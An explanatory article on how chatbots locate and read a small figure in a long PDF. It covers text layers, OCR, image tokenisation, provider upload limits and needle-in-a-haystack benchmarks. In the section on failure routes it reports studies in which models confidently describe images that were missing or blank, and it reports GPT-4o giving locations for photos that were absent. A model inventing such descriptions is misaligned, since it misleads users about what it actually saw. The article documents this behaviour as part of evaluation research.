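# How well chatbots find and read a single figure in a long PDF

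## The task and its four steps

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer questions about PDF files. The text is enough to answer many questions, but others depend on a detail that appears only in a picture, such as one bar of a chart, a part number on an engineering drawing, or a molecule in a reaction scheme. When the document has a hundred pages or more, researchers call the detail a needle and the document a haystack. To answer correctly, the chatbot has to find the picture and read it, which are different abilities.

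A user might upload a 200-page chemistry thesis and ask which compound is numbered 14 in one of its figures. The figure is on page 87. The student drew it by hand and scanned it, and it shows a dozen molecules with a number under each. In this example, number 14 is 3-chlorophenol, a ring of six carbon atoms with an OH group on one corner and a chlorine atom two corners away. A chemist who turned to the page would answer in seconds.

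Many compounds in a chemistry thesis are documented nowhere else, unlike chlorophenol, which is in every supplier's catalogue. *Enhancing the Discovery of Chemistry Theses by Registering Substances* reports that a chemical synthesis thesis at the University of Alabama typically contains many more than a handful of new preparations. The CAS Registry, a large database of chemical substances, typically lists two or fewer substances for each of the university's chemistry theses.

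To answer the user, the system must convert the file into a form a language model can process, find page 87 and the right figure on it, read the drawing, and relate it to its caption and the surrounding text. The difficulty of each step depends a good deal on how the PDF stores its contents.

### What a PDF stores

Adobe developed the PDF format, and version 1.7 became an international standard in 2008 (Library of Congress, 2020). A PDF is meant to look the same on every screen and printer, so Adobe's specification treats a page as a list of painting instructions. A viewer starts with a blank page and carries out the instructions in order, and each new mark covers whatever is under it. Most marks come from text objects, which place characters in a given font; path objects, which draw lines and curves; and image objects, which store pictures such as photographs and scans as rectangular grids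 of colour values.

Even the characters in a PDF lack most of the structure that a human reader takes for granted. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), a paper about software for extracting text from PDFs, shows how its own title is stored. The letter "o" is at horizontal position 70.9, "l" at 86.5 and "m" at 93.6, all at the same height, each with its font and size. Nothing marks the letters as one word, or the word as a title, so software has to work out words, lines and reading order from the coordinates.

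The machine-readable characters in a PDF make up its text layer. PDF viewers use this layer when someone selects or searches for text. Common extraction programs also use it and, as *AdaParse* (2025) explains, retrieve whatever text the file contains. These programs are fast but fail when the text is missing or bad.

How much of a figure reaches the text layer depends on how its author made it. If the student had drawn the molecules in chemistry software and exported them, the file might hold the bonds as path objects and the atom symbols as characters. The text layer would then contain "OH", "Cl" and "14", but not which atom is attached to which. A scanned figure is a raster figure, meaning that the file stores all of it as pixels, and the text layer normally contains nothing from it.

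A text search cannot find the drawing of compound 14 because it compares the characters of the query with the characters in the text layer. In the scan, the "14" is not a character but a patch of dark pixels, stored in the same way as the bonds, the paper grain and any dust on the scanner glass. W3C's accessibility guidance *Performing OCR on a scanned PDF document to provide actual text* describes the content of a scanned document as "images, not searchable text". A search for "14" in the thesis will still produce plenty of hits, such as reaction times, dates, reference numbers and perhaps a sentence about the melting point of compound 14, but not the drawing. Searching for "3-chlorophenol" works only if the student also typed that name somewhere.

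Optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of pictured text into characters, can add a text layer to a scanned document. Without it, as *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) points out, a scanned PDF may contain no text at all. But OCR makes mistakes, and a wrong character looks the same in the text layer as a right one. *pdfbox and hamburgers the story continues* (2007), a post on a Cambridge chemistry blog, describes a thesis whose text seemed real because a reader could select it. When the text was extracted, the "13" in a heading came out as "J3". The page was a scan, and the OCR software had misread the 1. If the label "14" became "J4" in the same way, a search for "14" would miss the figure and give no sign of an error.

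OCR also does not recover the molecule, since bonds are not characters. Turning a structural drawing into text, such as SMILES (a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters), takes another kind of recognition. Chemists ran into the limits of text extraction well before chatbots existed. *Extracting and re-using research data from chemistry e-theses* describes the SPECTRa-T project, in which a text-mining program searched theses for experimental data. The program could not identify the chemical objects in the PDF versions because of data corruption and lost formatting, but it got usable material from the word-processor versions.

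### Tokens, images and the context window

Current chatbots do not have to rely on the text layer, because they run on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The chatbots discussed here are general-purpose products rather than programs built for chemistry.

A language model works on tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model writes by choosing one token after another. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, gives the standard formula for the probability of a text of $n$ tokens:

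$$P(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 w_2 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given all the tokens before it and the image, if there is one.

For that, the model needs the image in a form it can process together with words. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual three-part design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. A projector converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for text. The language model then processes both together and produces the answer. In many systems, the encoder first cuts the image into small squares, and the unit that represents one square is called a visual token.

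For a document, the image is usually a page image, which is the PDF page rendered as a grid of pixels. Rendering carries out the painting instructions, so typed words, drawn lines and scanned figures all become pixels in one picture. This picture includes the molecule that was missing from the text layer, but may not show it in much detail. According to *Vision*, the image guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, one visual token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. A US letter page rendered at 100 pixels per inch measures 850 by 1,100 pixels and takes 31 × 40 = 1,240 visual tokens. At that size, a number in ten-point type is about ten pixels tall. The label "14" is smaller than one square, so the model has to read it from a token or two that also encode whatever lies next to it.

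The context window is the amount of material, measured in tokens, that a model can use when it generates an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, distinct from the much larger body of data used to train the model. The user's question, earlier messages, page images, extracted text and the answer itself all take up space in the window.

### Four routes to one wrong answer

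Suppose the chatbot replies, "Compound 14 is 4-chlorophenol," when the correct answer is 3-chlorophenol. Both are real substances made of the same atoms, and they differ only in the chlorine's position on the ring. A failure at any of the four steps could have caused this error.

The figure may never reach the model if the software passes on only the text layer or the upload goes wrong. The file type can also be the cause. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini treats files in formats other than PDF as plain text, so their charts and diagrams are lost. Ideally, the chatbot then reports that it has no figure to look at, but it may instead build an answer from the material it does have. If the thesis discusses 4-chlorophenol at length, for example, the chatbot is likely to guess that name.

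Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied the extreme form of this failure. They asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without attaching any image, and the models often described the missing picture in detail, with no sign of doubt. They warn that the same can happen after a faulty upload. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced images with blank ones and found that most of the fabricated answers gave no sign that the image was blank. Neither study shows that every system behaves like this today, and Hong and Quan found the behaviour almost gone in the newest model family they tested. But a detailed description is still poor evidence that the model received the picture.

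Failing to find the right page has a different cause from the other failures, but it looks much the same to the user. Page numbers alone can cause it. If a thesis opens with twelve pages of front matter numbered in Roman numerals, the page with "87" printed at the bottom is the ninety-ninth page of the file. Anthropic's *PDF support* advises users to give the number that the PDF viewer shows, which suggests that the confusion is common enough to matter. Students also restart their compound numbering in each chapter, so a thesis may contain several compounds labelled 14. The chatbot may then correctly describe a drawing of 4-chlorophenol that is not the one the user asked about. A user who skims the thesis to check the answer may find that same drawing and take it as confirmation.

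The model can find the right figure and still misread it. It may put the chlorine on the wrong corner, overlook a faint line, or attach the number 14 to a neighboring molecule. According to Anthropic's guide, shrinking a large image can make its text less legible, and mistakes are possible with low-quality, rotated or very small images. A scanned hand drawing probably counts as low-quality. The user then gets an answer with the right page, the right elements and a plausible chemical name, and cannot tell that it is wrong without knowing chemistry.

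The last step is to use the text around the figure, since the drawing is sometimes incomplete without it. Chemists often draw one skeleton with a placeholder such as "R" and list in the caption what R stands for in each compound, so a chatbot that ignored the text would fail on many figures. But a chatbot can also give the text too much weight or connect the wrong parts. For example, page 86 might mention 4-chlorophenol as a starting material, and the chatbot might transfer the name to compound 14. Or the student might have made a typing error, so that the text and the drawing disagree. The chatbot can then support its wrong answer with a genuine quotation from the thesis, which makes this kind of error more persuasive than the others.

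Readers can't tell these cases apart by how fluent the answer is, and the formula above partly explains why. The model generates its answer token by token in every case. A missing or blurred image changes the probabilities, and training can make "I cannot read this figure" a likely continuation, but the procedure does not require the model to stop when the evidence is bad.

The user needs a different remedy for each kind of failure: uploading the file again, giving another page number, supplying an enlarged copy of the figure, or asking about the drawing and the text separately. People who build such systems also need to tell these failures apart, but a single accuracy score combines unrelated ones. They can rule out one cause by giving the model the right pages. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test questions about real PDFs, includes a condition in which the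 model receives only the "gold pages", those that human annotators marked as holding the evidence for each answer. If the model still answers wrongly, the error did not come from the search for the page.

### Fitting, finding and interpreting

The context window size that providers advertise determines only whether a document fits. At 1,240 visual tokens a page, the thesis's 200 page images take 248,000 tokens. Anthropic puts the text of a typical page at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, which adds 300,000 to 600,000. The total is under the one million tokens that the company's current models accept, but far over the 200,000 that some older ones accept. When a file does not fit, something has to select pages before the model can answer, and that selection may leave out page 87.

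Even if the thesis fits in the context window, the model may not find the figure in it. Anthropic says that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". The model might, for example, answer from page 112, which gives different numbers for a different scheme.

Finally, interpretation depends very little on the size of the context window. A model that can fit five times as many pages does not get a sharper image of each page. If the chlorine atom is blurred in the page image, it will be just as blurred when that page is the only one in the document.

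## What a chatbot receives when it is given a PDF

The provider's servers convert a PDF before the model processes it, and the sharpness of page 87 depends on that conversion. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) convert PDFs in broadly the same way, but they allow very different amounts of visual detail per page. Most people use an app, such as the Claude or ChatGPT website, while developers use an application programming interface (API) to send files to a model from their own programs. Each company's app and API follow different rules, and an app may drop pictures that the API would keep.

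### From page to tokens

To convert a PDF, the provider's software first extracts the characters from each page's text layer. This produces nothing for page 87, which is a scan, unless someone has run OCR on it.

The software also renders each page as an image, at a resolution measured in dots per inch (dpi). An A4 page measures 210 by 297 mm, so at 200 dpi it becomes 1,654 by 2,339 pixels. When a user sends a PDF to Claude, Anthropic's servers render the pages at dimensions the user cannot control, according to the company's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*.

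If the image is larger than the model accepts, the software shrinks it. Anthropic publishes its exact rule for this. Since one visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high costs

$$N = \lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Anthropic allows 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 of each for older ones. An image that breaks either limit shrinks to the largest size that satisfies both and keeps its proportions.

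For ordinary pages, the token limit matters more than the pixel limit. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at 130 dpi measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit, but the page takes up 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so an older model receives it shrunk to 924 by 1,307 pixels. The software then adds blank strips at the bottom and right to make each side a multiple of 28 pixels, so that the image divides evenly into patches.

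Most of the loss happens in the shrinking, which merges neighbouring pixels into one. No later step can separate them again.

Finally, the model receives the extracted text along with the visual tokens, so it does not have to read printed words from the pixels.

### What the programming interfaces allow

A 200-page thesis is within the page limits of all three APIs, though for Anthropic this requires a context window of at least one million tokens. Anthropic accepts 600 pages per request with a window that size and 100 with a smaller one. Google accepts 1,000 pages. OpenAI's *File inputs* lists no page limit, but it limits the files in a request to 50 MB in total. Google also has a 50 MB limit. A 200-page file can therefore average 250 KB per page, which is plenty for typed text but tight for colour scans.

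The companies differ more in how they limit visual detail. Google sets the number of tokens per page rather than the number of pixels. Google's *Media resolution* lists a default of about 560 visual tokens for a PDF page in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, which developers can lower to 280 or raise to 1,120. Google's general guide to PDFs still gives 258 tokens a page, which seems to be left over from earlier models. A developer who relied on that figure would underestimate a document's token count by more than half. Google does not charge for the extracted text.

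OpenAI divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At the "high" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 2,500 patches per image, and OpenAI bills each patch as 1.2 tokens. At "low", the whole image has to fit into 512 by 512 pixels. For PDFs, OpenAI uses high by default for GPT-5.6 and later models and low for earlier ones, so a developer who moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 without changing anything else would have sent much sharper pages.

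| | Claude 4.7 and later | Gemini 3 and 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 128 MB per request | 50 MB | 50 MB per request |
| Page limit | 600 (100 with a smaller context window) | 1,000 | none listed |
| Text and page images both supplied | yes | yes | yes |
| Visual detail per PDF page | up to 4,784 tokens | about 560 tokens by default | up to 2,500 patches by default |
| Setting for PDF pages | none | low, medium, high | low, high |

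OpenAI's sizing rules cover images in general and list GPT-6 Astra but not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so the last column assumes they also apply to PDF pages and the newer model. The token counts are a poor way to rank the companies because each trains its own vision encoder, and a Gemini token may well carry more information than a Claude token. But within one company's models, more tokens per page generally means more detail.

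Even an API can leave out a PDF's images. Amazon's Bedrock service offers access to Claude through an interface called Converse. In May 2026, Anthropic warned that Converse passed on only extracted text unless the developer turned on citations, which seem unrelated to images. A three-page PDF took about 1,000 tokens in text-only mode and about 7,000 with page images, so an unexpectedly low token count is a sign that the images may be missing.

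### What the apps leave out

According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app analyzes both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages. It processes only the text of PDFs with 101 to 1,000 pages, so the model doesn't see their figures, and it rejects longer files.

The example thesis has 200 pages, so the model can't see compound 14 in the Claude app. Through Anthropic's API, the same model would receive all 200 page images, provided the request has the full context window. A user who got good answers about figures in a 90-page report would have little reason to expect the app to leave out the figures in the thesis. The omission is also hard to notice because the model can still discuss the thesis at length from its text.

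Claude users can also store files in a project and use them across several chats. For project files, Anthropic lists "text extraction only (except for multimodal PDFs)" and a limit of 30 MB per file, compared with 500 MB for a file attached to a chat. Anthropic does not explain which PDFs count as multimodal, so attaching a PDF directly to the chat is safer when the question is about a figure.

OpenAI recently changed which ChatGPT plans can read images in PDFs. In June 2026, its *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* limited this feature to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. On every other plan, according to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, ChatGPT extracted the digital text and discarded any images. By early December, OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* no longer made this distinction and stated that ChatGPT can analyze text and images in PDFs, including charts and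 diagrams. A user who concluded in spring that ChatGPT could not read figures may have been seeing the effect of the earlier rule.

ChatGPT may not receive the images embedded in a PDF if the user saves the PDF as a project file or as background knowledge for a custom version of ChatGPT. OpenAI advises attaching the PDF directly to the chat or uploading the image separately.

Long files are also a problem, even when the app reads pictures. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, as it stood in June 2026, describes a limit of 110,000 tokens for uploaded material. ChatGPT puts the beginning of a longer document into the context window and leaves the rest in a search index, from which it fetches passages that seem relevant to the question. The index finds images through the text associated with them, so a scanned page with no text is hard to find.

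OpenAI estimated that about 350 pages of mixed text and images fill the 110,000 tokens. That is about 314 tokens a page, while a single page image at high detail can take nearly 3,000 through the API. The app evidently cuts tokens somewhere, and OpenAI says it scales images automatically to save space. The guide describes older models with a 128,000-token context window, so the numbers may have changed, but the difference shows why an API test is weak evidence about an app.

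The size of the Gemini app's context window depends on the subscription. In April 2026, Google listed 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 with the cheapest one and one million with the more expensive ones. If the app used the API's default of 560 tokens a page, 32,000 tokens would hold 57 page images and no text. The New School's *Upload & Analyze Files in Gemini Apps*, a university's guide for its staff and students, lists upload limits of 10 files per prompt and 100 MB per document. An app may therefore accept a file far larger than the model can process at once.

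### How much of a small drawing survives

Suppose that one molecule in the thesis takes up 6 by 4 cm on an A4 page. Its share of the page is

$$\frac{6 \times 4}{21.0 \times 29.7} = \frac{24}{623.7} \approx 3.8\%$$

If Gemini's 560 tokens are spread evenly over the page, the molecule gets about 22 of them. Each token then covers a square slightly more than 1 cm wide, about the size of one six-membered ring in a typical drawing, so one or two tokens have to represent the ring, its substituents and their positions. The molecule gets 43 tokens at the high setting and 11 at the low setting.

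Assuming that the tokens are spread evenly over the page is a simplification, because an encoder can combine information from neighbouring patches and Google does not publish how its tokens map onto the page. Still, by this estimate only 4% of the tokens describe the drawing. The rest describe margins, paragraphs and other molecules.

Claude's and OpenAI's rules are stated in pixels, so a single mark can be followed through their conversions. A good test is the stereo wedge, a thin filled triangle that chemists draw for a bond pointing towards the viewer. A hashed wedge, made of short parallel lines, shows a bond pointing away. 3-chlorophenol is flat and needs neither, but in many other molecules, confusing the two turns the compound into its mirror image, which may act as a different drug or have no useful effect.

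A wedge that is 1 mm wide at its broad end measures 200 / 25.4 = 7.9 pixels at 200 dpi. The table applies the published limits to an A4 page rendered at that resolution. Providers may render uploaded PDFs at a lower resolution, which preserves less detail.

| | Page image (pixels) | Width of a 1 mm wedge (pixels) | Patches on the 6 × 4 cm molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 1,654 × 2,339 | 7.9 | – |
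| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,624 × 2,296 | 7.7 | 183 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,335 × 1,888 | 6.4 | 95 |
| Older Claude models | 924 × 1,307 | 4.4 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 362 × 512 | 1.7 | 7 |

Newer Claude models receive the wedge almost unchanged. Older ones receive it at just over half its original width, and at OpenAI's low setting it is hard to tell from a plain line.

Hashed wedges blur more easily. If their short lines are 0.5 mm apart, the spacing is 3.9 pixels before rescaling and 2.2 pixels after rescaling for an older Claude model. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat, one for the line and one for the gap, or it blurs into an even grey. At 2.2 pixels, the pattern may still be barely visible. At OpenAI's low setting, the spacing is 0.9 pixels, and the lines merge into a grey mark that could be any kind of bond.

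These numbers show only whether the detail reaches the model, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

### Scans, vector drawings, rotated pages and small print

A drawing exported from chemistry software usually renders sharply at any resolution, and the model may receive an atom label such as "Cl" both as characters and as pixels. The file also stores the exact coordinates of every bond, but the providers supply only text and page images, so the model receives the bonds only as pixels.

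Rendering a scanned page at a higher resolution does not add detail. If the library scanned the thesis at 150 dpi, a 1 mm wedge is 5.9 pixels wide in the file, and rendering the page at 600 dpi only enlarges the blurred image. The provider may not run OCR to supply a missing text layer. Google's guide for its cloud platform lists OCR for scanned PDFs as "not used by default" with the models that give each page 560 tokens. By default, those models have to read the caption and body text, as well as the drawing, from the page image.

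Wide reaction schemes cause trouble because authors often turn them sideways to fit the page. Anthropic and Google advise users to turn pages upright before uploading, and OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and images. OpenAI also mentions trouble with graphs that use solid, dashed and dotted lines to mean different things. Chemical drawings, which its warning does not cover, rely on similar distinctions.

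Small print has the same problem as the wedge. The six-point font of a subscript, such as the 1 in "R₁", is about 2.1 mm high. That is 17 pixels at 200 dpi, 9 in an older Claude model and less than 4 at OpenAI's low setting. The digit itself is shorter than the font's full height.

Page size also matters, because the token budget is the same for every page, whatever its area. A fold-out A3 diagram has twice the area of an A4 page but gets the same 560 tokens from Gemini, so a 6 by 4 cm detail on it gets 11 tokens instead of 22.

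### What a user can do

The simplest remedy is to extract page 87 and upload it as a separate PDF. In the Claude app, this brings the file under the 100-page threshold, so the model receives the figure, which it otherwise would not. It also removes the other 199 pages, which can distract the model. The page image usually doesn't get any sharper. ChatGPT may be an exception because it scales images automatically to save space in the context window, but OpenAI does not state whether shorter files get sharper images. If the question needs more than one page, the relevant chapter will often be short enough to upload instead.

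Exporting the page as an image, such as a PNG, can raise the resolution. Google's API gives an image 1,120 tokens by default, twice as many as a PDF page, and offers a 2,240-token setting that is not available for PDFs. OpenAI's API has an "original" setting for images, which OpenAI recommends for fine visual detail and which GPT-6 Astra uses by default. This setting keeps all 1,654 by 2,339 pixels of the A4 page, using 3,848 patches. The limit is 30,000 patches, so the API would reject the same page at 600 dpi, which needs about 34,000.

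Cropping helps most when the token limit per image is low. If the user cuts out the 6 by 4 cm molecule and sends it to Gemini as an image, the drawing gets up to 1,120 tokens instead of 22. With Claude, the gain depends on the source. A vector drawing rendered at 600 dpi gives a crop of 1,417 by 945 pixels, which gets 1,734 tokens instead of 183, and the wedge is now 24 pixels wide. A crop from a 200 dpi scan is only 472 by 315 pixels and gets 204 tokens, so rescanning the original at a higher resolution would help more. Some models can crop and enlarge images themselves, but this can't add detail that is missing from the pixels they have.

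Anthropic advises against cropping away important context just to enlarge the text. For compound 14, the crop should include the printed number and enough of the neighbouring drawings to show which molecule the number labels. The user can type the caption into the message.

Developers can also raise the resolution setting for PDFs. Google recommends medium because it finds that quality "typically saturates at medium" and a higher setting rarely improves OCR on standard documents. But it suggests higher settings for intricate visual details, and a page of hand-drawn molecules is closer to that than to a standard document. Most app users don't have this setting. Their closest substitute is a separate, upright image of the figure, and Anthropic suggests making it at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Saving the image without heavy JPEG compression also helps, since compression blurs thin lines and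 small characters.

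## Tests that plant a detail in a long document

Even if page 87 reaches the model as a sharp image, the model still has to find it among 199 others. Researchers often test this by hiding a detail in a long document. They know where the detail is and what the right answer is, so they can move it, lengthen the document around it, and record when the model starts to miss it.

### The original text test

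Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack*, a set of test programs published in November 2023, made the method popular. The haystack consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, according to *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, a guide from Arize, which sells evaluation tools. The tester cuts the essays to a chosen length and inserts an unrelated sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The sentence's depth is its distance from the top as a percentage of the whole text.

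The tester then asks what the best thing to do in San Francisco is and tells the model to use only the text provided. The tester repeats this with documents of different lengths and with the detail planted at different depths, then plots the results on a grid, with length along one side, depth along the other, and each square coloured by accuracy.

*LLM Context Length Testing* contains the charts for two models from 2023. GPT-4, tested up to 128,000 tokens, started to miss the planted sentence in long texts when it was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1, tested up to 200,000 tokens, became steadily less accurate as the text grew. Each of the 225 squares in the GPT-4 chart seems to show the result of only one or two trials, so a single bad square may be due to chance.

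The test is easier than it looks because the question repeats much of the needle. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a forum post that describes a replication, gives the question as "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" Six words in a row, "thing to do in San Francisco", also appear in the planted sentence, and probably nowhere else in the essays, so an ordinary text search would find the needle. A text search would not work for the question about compound 14, because the label in the scanned figure is not searchable text.

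### Harder text versions

Chroma, a company that makes search databases, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, for its report *Context Rot*. It found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Many of the newest models at the time were getting near-perfect scores on the standard needle test, but Chroma points out that this test typically measures direct word matching.

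A test called NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", removes most of the words shared by the question and the needle. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues introduced NoLiMa in 2025 and found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept.

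A model may guess the right answer without finding the needle, so *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa by requiring the model to cite the planted sentence as evidence. The haystacks contain up to a million characters, or very roughly 250,000 tokens, and some also contain a second needle that contradicts common knowledge. For instance, a sentence that put the Semper Opera House in Paris would show whether the model answers from the document or from memory.

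Planting several similar needles also makes the test harder. OpenAI's version, MRCR, uses long artificial conversations that contain similar pieces of writing. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The model has to tell the poems apart and keep track of their order, not just find the word "tapirs".

Scores on the eight-needle version rose quickly in 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, lists 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at one million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and one million. All three models accepted a million tokens, but their scores differed widely. The programmer Simon Willison reports that later in the year GPT-6 Astra reached 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and one million.

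So at least one current model can reliably find a passage of text in a document much longer than the thesis. But MRCR questions still name the topic of the passage in words, and the haystack contains only text, so Astra's score is weak evidence that it can find a drawing.

### Needles in pictures

The first versions of the test that used pictures had a flaw similar to the word overlap. To demonstrate Gemini 1.5, Google wrote a sentence on one frame of a long video and asked the model for the sentence. *Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) objects that this mostly tests whether a model can read text in an image. Its own test uses ordinary photographs and questions such as "For the image containing a truck, is there a dog?" Only one photo in the set shows a truck, but others may show dogs, so the model has to find the truck and then check that photo for a dog.

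Given only one photo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model InternVL2-8B did about as well as a program built for detecting objects, but accuracy fell as the number of photos grew. The models could evidently read the photos, so their main weakness was finding the right one. An unfavourable position in the sequence could also lower performance by up to 25%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with photos near the beginning, while GPT-4o did worst with those in the middle. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) found strong position effects even with pictures as simple as coloured handwritten digits.

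Wu and colleagues also tried a workaround in which one model captioned each photo and a second model read only the captions. At 20 photos, this matched or beat the open models that looked at the photos directly, even though the captions were written without the question. The language model that read the captions handled irrelevant text better than the open models handled irrelevant pictures.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved the test closer to real documents in *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack*. Their benchmark, MM-NIAH, joins web pages into documents of 1,000 to 72,000 tokens with up to 36 images. A text needle is a statement inserted between sentences. For image needles, they paste a small cartoon into one of the images and ask the model which of four cartoons appears in the document. Other tasks require the model to count several needles or reason about them.

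All the models tested on both kinds of needle did considerably worse with pictures than with text. In long documents, some models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices, partly because they produced gibberish instead of an answer. In the counting task, models had to list the number of cartoons in each image. Their lists often had the wrong length, so they got even the number of images wrong.

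*Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMNeedle, a test of how precisely a model can locate a picture. The model receives up to ten large images, each of which may be a grid of smaller photos, and a caption describing one photo. It must give the photo's image number, row and column, or −1 if no photo fits the caption. Stitching photos into grids let the team show a model 640 photos at once, even though some APIs then accepted only ten images.

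The answer format separates near misses from complete failures. The table gives GPT-4o's results with ten images. The last column covers trials where the described photo was missing.

| Photos in each image | Photos in total | Correct image | Correct image, row and column | Correctly reported as missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 89.4% |
| 4 | 40 | 87.2% | 81.8% | 34.8% |
| 16 | 160 | 45.0% | 26.9% | 1.3% |
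| 64 | 640 | 17.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

A random choice among ten images is right 10% of the time, so 17.8% is not much better than guessing. GPT-4o located the right photo 83.0% of the time when it received one image with 16 photos, and 26.9% of the time when it received ten such images. Each photo was 256 pixels wide in both cases, so the drop was not due to smaller photos.

Results on the largest grids are harder to interpret because they may also depend on whether the model can make out the photos. A grid of 64 photos is 2,048 pixels wide, but Claude 3 accepted at most 1,092, which leaves about 137 pixels for each photo. In the team's preliminary studies, people could not effectively recognise these photos below 256 pixels. Claude 3 Opus scored zero on ten such grids, but this could be because the photos were too small to recognise rather than because its search failed.

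The trials with a missing photo test abstention, or whether a model says that the document does not contain the answer. With 160 photos, GPT-4o gave a location for the missing photo in almost 99% of these trials. Claude 3 Opus correctly reported 38.4% of the missing photos as missing, but it located the photo in only 0.4% of the trials where it was present. A test without missing-photo trials can make a model look better than it is. The small model Fuyu-8B never answered −1, the answer for a missing photo, so it scored 100% for recognising that a photo was present, but it located none among the ten images.

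Wang and colleagues also checked how many trials a test like this needs and found that accuracy settled after about 500. Each square of the GPT-4 chart was based on only one or two.

Newer models still had trouble with picture needles in 2025. *MMLONGBENCH* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on tasks from Visual Haystacks and MM-NIAH at five fixed lengths. As the length grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the average needle score fell from 84.7 to 73.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 79.6 to 57.1 for GPT-4o, and from 68.3 to 43.1 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The hardest task was the version of Visual Haystacks in which several photos matter. With only about 22 photos, even the best models struggled to pass 80%, and most scored just above the 50% expected from guessing.

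### Document Haystack

The picture tests described so far use photographs and web pages. *Document Haystack* (Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues, 2025) uses documents as long as the thesis. The Amazon team took 25 annual financial reports, each over 200 pages, and cut each report to eight different lengths, from 5 to 200 pages. They planted 5 needles in the 5-page versions, 10 in the 10-page versions and 25 in all the longer ones. The test has 8,250 questions in total. The needles are spread evenly. In a 100-page version, the first is on a random page from 1 to 4, the second on a page from 5 to 8, and so on.

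A text needle is a short statement printed over the page, such as "The secret sport is 'basketball'", in varying colours, sizes and fonts. In the other half of the benchmark, a picture of a basketball replaces the last word. The question always takes the form "What is the secret sport in the document?"

A model could answer some picture questions without reading the printed words, for example by looking for the only piece of sports equipment in the report. To prevent this, the versions with 25 or more pages include five secret animals and five secret objects, numbered 1 to 5. To name "Animal #3", the model has to connect the printed label with the picture beside it. A reader does much the same when matching the number 14 to the molecule above it.

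Huybrechts and colleagues tested Amazon's Nova Lite, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on three kinds of input: extracted text with text needles, 200-dpi page images with text needles, and 200-dpi page images with picture needles. The team did not upload the PDF files because few providers supported that directly. GPT-4o-mini could not process the longest versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

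| Needle and input | Model | 5 pages | 25 pages | 50 pages | 100 pages | 200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text needle, extracted text | Nova Lite | 100.0 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 91.8 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 97.5 | – |
| Text needle, page images | Nova Lite | 100.0 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 69.6 | 62.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.2 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
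| | GPT-4o-mini | 96.0 | 89.3 | 86.1 | – | – |
| Picture needle, page images | Nova Lite | 84.0 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6 | 67.4 | 56.8 | 43.5 | 38.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 43.2 | 39.4 | 26.9 | – | – |

At 200 pages, accuracy was about 90 to 92% with extracted text, 52 to 63% when the models had to read the same statements from page images, and 37 to 39% when the value was a picture. Most of Gemini's loss came from the switch from text to page images. Nova Lite lost about as much accuracy from that switch as from the change from written values to pictures.

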